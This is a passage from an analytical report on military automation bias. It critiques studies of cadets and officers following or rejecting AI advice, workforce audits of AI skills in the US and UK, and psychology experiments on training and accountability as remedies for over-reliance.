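The table has two rates for following wrong advice, calculated over different sets of rounds. The 3.9% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Wrong advice came up in about half of the rounds. Counting only those rounds, the rate is 7.8% for the cadets (20 errors in roughly 258 rounds) and 18.0% for the civilians (143 in roughly 796). The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Kahn and colleagues ran it on 870 rounds with wrong advice. Adjusting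 for age, sex, practice results, AI background and attitudes to AI changed the figures only slightly.

A commander who wants to know how well people resist bad advice needs the rate at which they follow wrong recommendations, because the rate of commission errors across all outputs also depends on how often the system is wrong. If a system were wrong once in 100 outputs, cadets with an 8.3% chance of following each wrong recommendation would make a commission error about once in 1,200 outputs. They might follow wrong recommendations more often than that 8.3%, because rare errors tend to get less scrutiny.

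The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians). However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, so it is a rough estimate of how often even these cadets would be misled.

### How often the cadets rejected good advice

The 44.4% rate of "aversion" (229 of 516 rounds) is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for rounds in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer, but their totals seem to include rounds in which it matched. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice in all, close to the 516 they report. If the total does include all of these rounds, then in many of the 229 cases the cadet had identified the aircraft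 correctly, received matching advice and sensibly kept the same answer.

If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they had already answered correctly in about 200 of the 258 rounds with right advice. That would leave only about 30 cases in which a cadet who was wrong turned down a correction. The true number was probably higher, because the real rounds were harder than practice. Even so, the 44.4% figure doesn't show that cadets refuse nearly half of the good advice they get. The similar figure for civilians also doesn't show that the two groups were equally willing to be corrected, because the civilians probably began with more wrong answers.

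Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They conclude that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce algorithm aversion. These figures only weakly support that conclusion, though it may well be right. To test it, researchers would have to count only the rounds in which a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

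Refusing good automated advice can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and trying to correct it makes a crash more likely. Pilots learn this as a rule for one manoeuvre with a well-tested system, whereas a targeting officer has no such rule for a detector whose accuracy varies with the weather.

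### How the cadets responded to claims about testing

In a study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets relied more on an adviser when they read that it was well tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The testing description made little difference to civilians, who changed 11.7% of their answers in one case and 11.4% in the other. The paper also gives overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, without explaining the discrepancy, so the contrast between the two descriptions is more informative than the exact percentages.

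Kahn and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's quality. Caring about testing is a good habit, but the cadets had only one sentence to go on, and the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on a supplier's assurance like this could be badly misled, as users of the Air Force's experimental targeting program would have been once its sensor changed. A harder test of critical interpretation would give cadets a short test report showing, for instance, that a detector does well in the desert and badly in snow, then measure whether they relied on it less for snowy images.

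### Whether training explains the difference

All West Point cadets study AI as part of the curriculum, and Kahn and colleagues think that this and their military training made the cadets more careful. The experiment can't establish that, because nobody assigned some cadets to the training and others to go without, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways.

The civilians took the survey in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is the same task in either year. The task is the same, but by 2025 many young people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to its spread since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one military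 academy, and the regression doesn't adjust for country.

Only 44.6% of the invited cadets took part. If conscientious cadets were more likely to volunteer, the results overstate how careful the whole class is.

The practice results are the most serious problem. The civilians got 52% right with no time limit and immediate feedback, when guessing between the two possible answers would have got 50% on average. Many of them had evidently not learned the task or weren't trying. People who can't tell two aircraft apart have no good reason to overrule an adviser described as extensively tested. When they follow its wrong advice they make a commission error, but they aren't necessarily relying on it more than they should, given what they know. The cadets, who got 77%, had better grounds for disagreeing. As with the bird-watchers and radiologists in other experiments, their advantage may have come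 from knowing the task rather than knowing about AI.

The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice results in the regression. But this adjustment removes only part of the effect of skill, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of it. Nearly one in five people would get at least four rounds right by guessing.

The regression also counts against the idea that AI lessons explain the cadets' advantage. If they did, people with more AI background would probably have made fewer errors, but the regression showed no clear relationship between the two. It tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study. But even that curve wouldn't clearly predict an advantage for the cadets. Their AI background scores averaged 0.41, and the earlier study's model predicts the most switching at about 0.42. (The studies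 calculate the scores slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.) The cadets' advantage might have come from general military training, the academy's selection of applicants, or taking the exercise seriously because their future job would involve such decisions.

West Point could measure the effect of its AI lessons by having half of a year group take them a term later than the other half and testing everyone before the later group starts. Both groups would have gone through the same admissions process and basic training in the same year.

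### The headlines

Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited and write that they "cannot definitively prove" that training made the cadets more careful. They are less guarded in their conclusion, where they write that the results suggest education and training "can mitigate certain cognitive biases".

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), leaves out the uncertainty. The article also describes the cadets as less likely "to trust a mistaken chatbot" and more likely to look at "the tool's own confidence indicators". But participants in the experiment read a recommendation and a sentence about testing, and none of them used a chatbot or saw a confidence score. An officer who read only the article could reasonably conclude that West Point had found a way to teach people to catch a language model's errors, which the experiment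 didn't examine.

The article also reports that 87.7% of cadets saw beneficial uses for AI, but that figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. Horowitz was more careful when he told Defense One that training against automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### What senior officers would trust

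*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) analyses usable survey answers from nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. These officers are much closer to targeting decisions than the cadets, who will not be running targeting cells for some years. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, collected the answers in October 2023.

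Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which people rate invented cases whose features vary at random. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature matters, even though every case combines several. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied its purpose, precision and degree of human control, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, the rules governing it, where it operated, and which other country had adopted it. Officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

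Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes and trusted AI more for collecting intelligence. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust averaged 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths, 0.31 lower than for those that caused the fewest. Whether an adversary such as China also used the technology made no clear difference.

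Officers also preferred AI that was subject to some regulation. Trust was practically the same under international rules (an average of 0.67) and American ones (0.66), although Lushenko emphasises international oversight. The officers seem to have cared more about whether there was any oversight than about who provided it. Lushenko also describes the officers as sceptical, and their written comments support this. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Their average ratings were less sceptical, since even fully autonomous systems scored a little above neutral.

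Another officer, writing about strike systems with no human to hold accountable, said, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." That wording mixes two measures, precision and accuracy. The detector in the hypothetical region of 10,000 buildings was about 95% accurate, but its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was only 15%. The officer may have understood the distinction and written in haste. Lushenko's survey couldn't show whether he or she did, because it told respondents how precise each system was and how many people it would kill, which takes most of the work to find out in a real operation.

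Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis, but the officers read about "a new AI-enabled military technology" used by Army forces. In an earlier article about the same survey, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, he presented it as evidence about AI on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards in both settings, and invites researchers who disagree to test this. Neither setting is much like that of an analyst deciding whether to believe a chatbot's summary of forty field reports.

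### What cadets would accept

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission.

This seems to conflict with the West Point results, in which cadets were more careful than civilians. But Lushenko compared cadets with senior officers and asked for opinions, while Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians and recorded what they did. Cadets could be more careful than civilians but less careful than senior officers. The reserve cadets may also have understood the error rates and put more weight on winning, a preference that a course in reading AI outputs would not change.

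In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) question the common assumption that young soldiers will simply trust AI. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher who argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes. He and Lushenko discussed their research with another philosopher, Adam Henschke, in the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said there that cadets "can be trained to trust and support" what the philosophers call minotaur warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers.

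Henschke replied that people's trust in a system is separate from whether the system deserves it. A course could lead cadets to trust an unreliable detector, so an armed force should not judge its training by how much trust rises. Sparrow added that growing up with a technology can make people less critical of it, because they no longer notice what an outsider would question. The reserve cadets' tolerance of errors is consistent with this, but the survey doesn't show why they were tolerant.

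### Attitudes and behaviour

The West Point experiment measured attitudes and behaviour, which were only loosely related. Cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a general scale of trust in AI, yet civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Responses to one questionnaire statement, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, fitted the groups' behaviour better. More civilians agreed than disagreed (by 27 percentage points), while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed (by 7 points). In the regression, however, participants' overall attitude to AI didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

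Stated trust also poorly predicted reliance among radiologists. Horowitz and Kahn found a somewhat stronger link in the nine-country study, where the participants who trusted AI least were also less likely to change their answers. The much larger sample in that study could reveal weaker relationships, but these are of little use for judging an individual operator.

Senior officers can also support a system that they privately doubt. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) calls this a serious problem. In the podcast, he attributed it to a military culture in which senior leaders describe AI as essential to staying ahead of an enemy and officers learn to go along. If he is right, some officers who approve a doubtful recommendation may have interpreted it correctly. More lessons on base rates would not help these officers, who need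 to be able to refuse without harming their careers.

The surveyed officers trusted AI more when a person shared control, but the survey didn't test how well they would exercise that control. Researchers could ask officers what share of a system's flags must be right before they would approve a strike, and an hour later give them recommendations from a system whose test record is below that figure. The number of strikes they approved would show how far they apply their own standards.

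### Who hasn't been tested

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but they tested only a single class of students who had not yet become officers. They suggest testing non-commissioned officers, officers in other branches of the armed forces, and officers in the middle or late stages of their careers. Lushenko surveyed experienced officers from the war colleges, but recorded only their opinions. He also cites a 2025 study of attitudes by Miron and colleagues, which found that senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations as the Americans.

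None of these studies was designed to measure how serving intelligence analysts, air-defence crews or members of targeting cells respond to wrong advice, and inferring their responses from those of cadets would be risky. Analysts know far more about their images than a cadet learns about aircraft in five practice rounds, which should help them. But they may also have spent months with a system that was usually right, which could make them check less. The lack of evidence on non-commissioned officers is especially important, because they do much of the daily work at the screens and most never attend an academy like West Point.

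The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors, which are among the errors that matter most to military operators and analysts, because participants could change an answer only after an adviser had spoken. Each cadet worked alone, and a cell in which a superior has told everyone to follow the software might behave quite differently. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments to find out. The advice was a single word, "friendly" or "enemy", which participants could check against a picture in a few seconds. An analyst with a two-page generated summary has many more claims to check, and the experiment didn't test how cadets would do with one.

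## Workforce audits and interviews on why the skills are scarce

Officials and officers often say that armed forces have too few people who understand AI. To find out whether the skill of interpreting AI outputs critically is scarce, researchers would have to count the jobs that require it, set a standard for it and test a sample of the people in those jobs. American and British auditors have instead looked at job codes, vacancies, plans and courses. Their findings are good evidence that both countries prepared poorly, but only indirect evidence that users have trouble reading outputs critically, because the auditors didn't test any users.

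### What American auditors found

The Government Accountability Office's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Department of Defense couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had made building such a workforce a priority in 2018. In 2021 its Joint AI Center interviewed people from 16 defence organisations, and 11 of the organisations said they hadn't started a workforce strategy partly because the AI workforce hadn't been defined. The centre then surveyed civilians who regarded themselves as doing AI work. About a quarter of the 93 who replied were operations researchers, and a few were meteorologists. Because respondents identified themselves, the survey can't show how many AI workers the department had or how skilled they were.

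By 2023 the department had described five AI jobs, whose holders build AI systems, test them, assess their risks and ethics, help users adopt them, or lead policy. None of these jobs covers the analyst who receives a detection or the officer who approves a strike. Planners had included users in a 2020 education strategy, which divided the entire workforce into six groups by training needs, but the codes that the department planned to enter in its personnel systems cover only the five specialist jobs. Even complete coding would therefore not show how many users can judge an output.

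In August 2024 the department promised to code the jobs by September 2026 and finish the remaining work by March 2027, and said it would need more money. GAO said that by September 2025 the department had sent no further information. It listed two of its three recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. In a second report, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

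The 2026 report, on the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI, comes closer to the daily use of outputs. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks. GAO warned that these ten systems can't represent the 378 that officials had counted by February 2026, and the three systems whose respondents didn't know may still be monitored. But if the office responsible for a system doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it, its users are unlikely to be getting regular reports of how often it is wrong.

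The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By July, almost 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). These figures show that the Pentagon gave people AI much faster than it hired people to oversee its use. They don't measure a shortage of training, because the office sets policy and doesn't train each user.

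### What Parliament and the Ministry of Defence found

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) concluded that very little information was available on what AI skills the Ministry of Defence thought it needed. Witnesses described "pocket experts" scattered across separate parts of the ministry. About 40 senior leaders had taken a digital course that, at that point, included one session on AI. The committee called the ministry's AI training "very limited" and wanted officers' professional education to spend more time on the subject.

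The witnesses gave their evidence nearly three years ago, in early 2024. Several worked for companies, including Palantir and Anduril, that sell AI to armed forces and may gain if the ministry thinks it is behind. The figure of 40 leaders is more reliable because it came from the ministry's second most senior civil servant, who had no obvious reason to understate it. The committee deliberately left out accountability, which a House of Lords committee had already examined, so its findings on skills are mostly about adopting AI.

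The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) describes the ministry's responsible use of AI as "at a formative stage". It lists 17 organisations that have each named a senior officer for the purpose, and reports that over half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. That is progress, but the ministry was assessing itself. The paper doesn't give the number of people trained or any test results. An ethics course may also never require students to find a mistake in an AI output.

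### Accounts from officers

For *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, Defense One asked a former senior military official who had worked on using AI in combat about measures to keep users' judgement sharp and monitor the effects of AI. The official said that because of the rush, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". Claims of missing training often rest on this kind of evidence. In this case, the official was unnamed, had left the job and was unsure whether the measures were in place.

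Michael Hay, a research psychologist at an Army leadership centre, writes for the Modern War Institute that the Army doesn't know how strongly automation bias will affect its units under the stress of combat. He wants the Army to study this at its combat training centres, for example by comparing rested soldiers with soldiers who haven't slept.

Interviews and essays like these can identify problems that an audit of job codes would miss, but they can't show how common the problems are, because people who worry about AI are more likely to write about it. The West Point cadets, who did better than civilians, are still the only military people whose tendency to follow wrong advice has been measured. Quite possibly, many serving analysts read outputs well and nobody has recorded it. With so many new users and so little training, though, it would be surprising if most analysts read them well.

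### Specialists before users

The US and Britain have both concentrated on people who build AI. The US Air Force offers graduates up to $30,000 towards their student loans in return for three years' work in science or technology, including AI. The British ministry can pay some digital specialists up to £18,000 a year extra. In the Defence Committee's chapter on skills, six paragraphs deal with specialists' careers and three with everyone else's understanding of AI. CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* had already criticised the Pentagon for focusing narrowly on recruiting technical talent.

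This is understandable, because armed forces compete with technology companies for programmers and notice when they lose them. Personnel records also show vacancies for data scientists, but they can show an intelligence section as fully staffed even if nobody in it understands base rates.

Users often received the tools before the training. About 1.5 million people were already using GenAI.mil when the White House ordered its AI curriculum in June 2026, according to Hale.

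Short postings probably make the shortage worse, though there is little direct evidence. American officers commonly change jobs every two or three years. If each person in a 20-person targeting cell stays for 24 months and takes six months to learn where the cell's detector tends to fail, about five are still learning at any time. If a supplier replaces the model once a year, everyone has to relearn part of this, and newcomers have fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

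Courses also struggle to keep up with changes in AI. The Pentagon added its five AI jobs to its workforce framework in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and planned to finish coding them four years later. In 2023 it began work on a list of AI competencies but dropped the idea within months, and officials noted how quickly the field was changing. The Defence Committee also warned that Britain may later need different skills from those it needs now.

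But rapid change is a weaker excuse for not teaching critical interpretation than for not teaching people to use a particular program. Analysts have to consider base rates and the age of an image whichever model they use. A course could teach this once, and units could issue a page of new test results when the model changes.

### What users can't find out

Even a well-trained user may be unable to get the facts needed to judge an output. An official at Anthropic told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also couldn't see how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had helped to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government and had reason to stress the risks. Still, if the account is right, an officer who asked the company how reliably its model compiled target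 lists would have got no figure.

Because of secrecy, a supplier can't test its model on a task it doesn't know about, and a user can't describe a classified task to a supplier's employee who lacks clearance. The former official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help everyday users. The armed forces can do some of the testing themselves, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has done for its Maven models, so secrecy explains missing information from suppliers better than it explains missing tests.

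Units could also learn from one another, but in the United States they have had trouble doing so. The council through which the Pentagon's organisations share advice on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that Air Force officials struggled to get other organisations' practices while setting up their own rules. These problems concerned policy rather than analysts' checks of particular outputs, but analysts also lacked a common standard for verifying AI-generated information at the time of the Chinese ship incident. An analyst who moves to another command may have to learn a new system and a new way of checking it.

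### Why doubt goes unrewarded

Hay argues that officers have a career incentive to follow AI. A commander who relies on personal judgement and is wrong may look reckless, but one who followed a recommendation can say they used the most advanced tool available. The table extends his argument to what a superior is likely to see after each decision.

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
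|---|---|---|
| The officer approved the strike | A quick success | A failure that the officer can partly blame on the software |
| The officer declined | A missed target, which looks like the officer's mistake | Usually nothing, because nobody finds out |

An officer who correctly refuses a strike may never get credit for it, since there is no wreckage to examine. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Hay offers no data on promotions or punishments. Elish's "moral crumple zone" also conflicts with it, because she expects the nearest human to take the blame. Both could be right if blame for approving a bad recommendation is usually shared, but the operator is punished in a few notorious cases.

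War increases the pressure. According to the former official, a force works through its prepared list of targets in about two weeks, and then commanders ask how fast the staff can generate more. Staff are under pressure in peacetime too. The headline of Hale's report about AI-written reports to Congress quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". A junior official would need confidence to reply that checking the draft against its sources would take another two days.

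Some officers see slow adoption as the main problem. In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (2026), Silver, Sick and two other serving officers say they want the armed forces to use AI much more in making decisions. They complain that people treat chatbots like search engines and often give up after hallucinations. They recommend training, and cite a study in which trained users completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than people without AI. They expressly leave trust and transparency for future research. Their advice could make staff more productive, but neither figure measures whether users noticed wrong answers. A soldier who stops using a chatbot after a hallucination may be showing algorithm aversion, or may have correctly concluded that the tool is bad at that task.

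Users could learn to tell these cases apart if they heard about more mistakes. After the Minab strike, only a handful of officers saw what investigators had learned, according to CNN. The closest audit to this problem, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), recommends that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, collect and apply lessons from buying AI, but it doesn't cover errors in use. The British ministry suggests that local officers in military units could report AI incidents, much as safety officers report accidents. These reports would help analysts only if they reached the people who had made the mistakes and others using the same model.

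Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check its outputs. Researchers have measured this loss among doctors, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for military analysts. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, told Defense One that officers must remain able to critique what AI gives them. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong prompts more often than crews with paper ones, and talked to each other less before deciding. If analysts also talk less, newcomers will have fewer chances to hear an experienced colleague explain why a label looks wrong.

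If incentives and missing feedback cause much of the shortage, training alone won't end it, because commanders must also be willing to hear about the errors that analysts learn to find. Heng, who studies decisions to use military force, argues that governments need to combine education in AI with institutions that keep audit trails and ways to challenge assumptions.

### How much statistics an analyst needs

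In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that analysts need AI literacy but not the computational and statistical training of people who build or run the tools. They should be able to tell what questions a tool can address, whether its training data resembles the data at hand, and what its output represents. Ellison thinks technical courses may not teach people to ask these things, and that even skilled developers often overlook them. Someone can learn to train an image detector without asking whether a vehicle near a barracks is a military target.

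Ellison also separates outputs that speed up work analysts could do themselves from outputs they couldn't have produced. He thinks modest extra training may be enough for the first kind, because analysts can do part of the work by hand and compare the results. But analysts who can check an output may not do so when they are busy, and in the mammogram experiment radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they could read the images themselves.

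The argument for teaching more statistics is that good questions often have numerical answers. An analyst who learns that launchers are rare in a district will know to distrust a score of 0.9, but without Bayes' rule may lower it only to 0.7 when the correct figure could be 0.08. A literacy course that left out such calculations would not teach people how far to adjust a suspect number. A very short course might do harm if Horowitz and Kahn's finding about people with a little AI knowledge holds for analysts.

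These calculations are simple enough for every analyst who uses AI outputs to learn, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Far fewer analysts need to know how to design a test of a detector, decide how many known vehicles the test should include, or tell whether two sensors make the same mistakes. The British ministry's plan allows for this division, with outside experts, some highly trained staff and basic literacy for everyone else.

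Ellison objects that analysts can't hand responsibility to specialists, who may have an interest in making a tool look impressive. This is a good reason not to rely on the supplier's engineers, but a weaker reason not to rely on a specialist who works for the unit and gains nothing from a sale. Finding enough specialists may be the harder problem. One for every 50 of Maven's 100,000 users would mean 2,000 people, all of whom could earn more elsewhere.

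Ellison writes that many analysts lack the understanding they need, but he relies on earlier publications and didn't test any analysts. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give one group of analysts a literacy course and a similar group a statistical one, then count the wrong outputs each group accepted and the right ones it rejected.

### Why a programmer is easier to test

An employer can test a programmer's code on a thousand cases in seconds. Accountability is harder to test because it depends partly on the job, including whether the person has the authority to refuse an order. A candidate can promise to refuse a doubtful strike, but nobody knows what he or she will do when a general is waiting. Transparency depends partly on the software, since even a conscientious analyst can't record the age of an image if the system doesn't show it.

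Examiners can test parts of both by asking an analyst to write a disclosure for a report, or by checking whether an operator notices an old date. But measuring how well someone catches rare errors takes a long time. Suppose good operators catch 80% of wrong outputs and poor ones catch 50%. In a test with five wrong outputs and a pass mark of four, about 26% of the good operators would fail and 19% of the poor ones would pass. With 20 wrong outputs and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to about 9% and 6%.

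If one output in 50 is wrong, as it might be with a fairly good system, a test with 20 errors needs 1,000 outputs. At 72 seconds each, checking them takes 20 hours. Examiners could shorten the test to two hours by making one output in five wrong, but candidates would soon notice and check more carefully than they do at work. Inserting known errors into ordinary shifts would avoid this, provided that somebody removes them before anyone can act on them.

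## Trials of training and accountability against over-reliance

A long test can measure how well someone catches errors, but it can't show whether a course taught them that skill. To test the course, researchers would have to train some people, leave similar people untrained, and count the errors each group makes, which nobody has done at West Point.

Psychologists have tested training and accountability as remedies for over-reliance since the 1990s, mostly with students at simulated controls. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, a 2024 overview from BrainFacts, reports that earlier remedies for automation bias had limited or mixed success and that relatively few new studies have tested any.

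### Letting trainees see the system fail

A laboratory in Berlin has tested failure training with a simulated spacecraft. Software keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within safe limits. When a part breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The aid can fail by sounding no alarm or by giving a false diagnosis. Participants can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they must do two other small tasks at the same time. Each reading stays visible for ten seconds.

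In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students and warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, it also failed during training, sounding no alarm for two of the ten faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% didn't notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen it fail also checked more while everything seemed normal, making about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the others.

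Three faults later the aid missed another, and the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The warned group had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. This makes the training more useful to an armed force, because a crew that learns from its first real failure may be hit in the process.

The same training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had learned that the alarm could fail didn't apply that lesson to the diagnosis. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had earlier exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Five of the 24 participants (about 21%) still followed a false diagnosis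 in the test. Because the numbers are so small, the experiment is better evidence that the training increased checking than that it prevented mistakes.

Other researchers tested 45 people a week after training and found the same narrow effect. Participants who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very likely to accept its false diagnoses. A course on a launcher detector would therefore need to include both launchers the detector misses and trailers it labels as launchers.

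In another, larger experiment from Berlin, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) told 88 students to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start of the test session. All 88 then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. The table shows how many followed the final, false diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before the false one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
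|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters overall, but nearly all of the difference came from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw 20, the difference was one person. These numbers are too small to show that the effect fades, but they give little reason to expect it to last through the hundreds of correct outputs that a targeting cell might see in a week.

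Some people checked the evidence and still missed the error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives a fuller account of the 88 students and reports another experiment, in which 18 people followed a false diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to refute it. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right, as if they were checking only out of routine.

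These 11 people would look careful in a log of their clicks. An instructor who wants to know whether trainees have really checked an output could ask them what the older image showed, or make them write down what they expect to see before opening it.

### Warnings and orders to check

Failure training needs a simulator and several hours, whereas a warning takes minutes. Skitka tested warnings in the experiment with 144 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. The aid gave six false instructions, which the students could detect from their gauges and map. Before flying, they received one of three sets of guidance:

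| Guidance | False instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and here are the two kinds of error people make with automation and how to prevent them | 2.59 |

The briefing on errors reduced commission errors by about a third, or 0.75 standard deviations. An order to check had no clear effect by itself, and neither did the word "Verify", which appeared beside every instruction on half of the screens. None of these measures reduced omission errors. The briefing may have worked because it gave students a reason to check, but the experiment can't confirm that. The students also flew immediately after hearing it, so it's unknown whether they would have remembered it a month later.

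*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic. Its abstract states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results contradict this if it means that instructions make no difference, but they are compatible with it if "prevented" means eliminated, because the students who heard the briefing still obeyed 43% of the false instructions. For an armed force, a short briefing that removes a third of commission errors would be worth having, but a commander couldn't rely on it as the only safeguard.

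### Making people answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) by telling groups of students that they would have to justify different aspects of their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for response times didn't have the same benefit.

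The likely reason is that checking takes time. Someone who must defend the accuracy of a decision has a reason to look at the gauges, while someone who must defend a response time has a reason to follow the aid's recommendation, which is usually the fastest option. An army that praises a targeting cell for getting through a thousand decisions an hour is holding it accountable for speed, even if regulations require judgement and care.

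Accountability also helped in a task closer to military work. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in a simulation, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students given the 60% aid generally made more errors than those given the 80% aid, but not if they were held accountable for their performance. Each of the four combinations of aid and accountability had only about 13 students.

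Professional pilots didn't respond in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated airliners fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making them accountable had no significant effect. One explanation is that professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, such an instruction might not add much for serving officers either.

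Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. This is not enough to conclude that armed forces should cultivate the feeling, because the researchers found the pattern when they looked back through the data. Pilots who had flown well may have been more willing to say that they felt responsible. More conscientious pilots might also both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking.

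### Games about bias for intelligence analysts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a programme called Sirius to test whether video games could train analysts to avoid common reasoning errors. One is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for and favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. Another is judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. An analyst makes this error by calling an object a launcher because it resembles one, without considering how rare launchers are.

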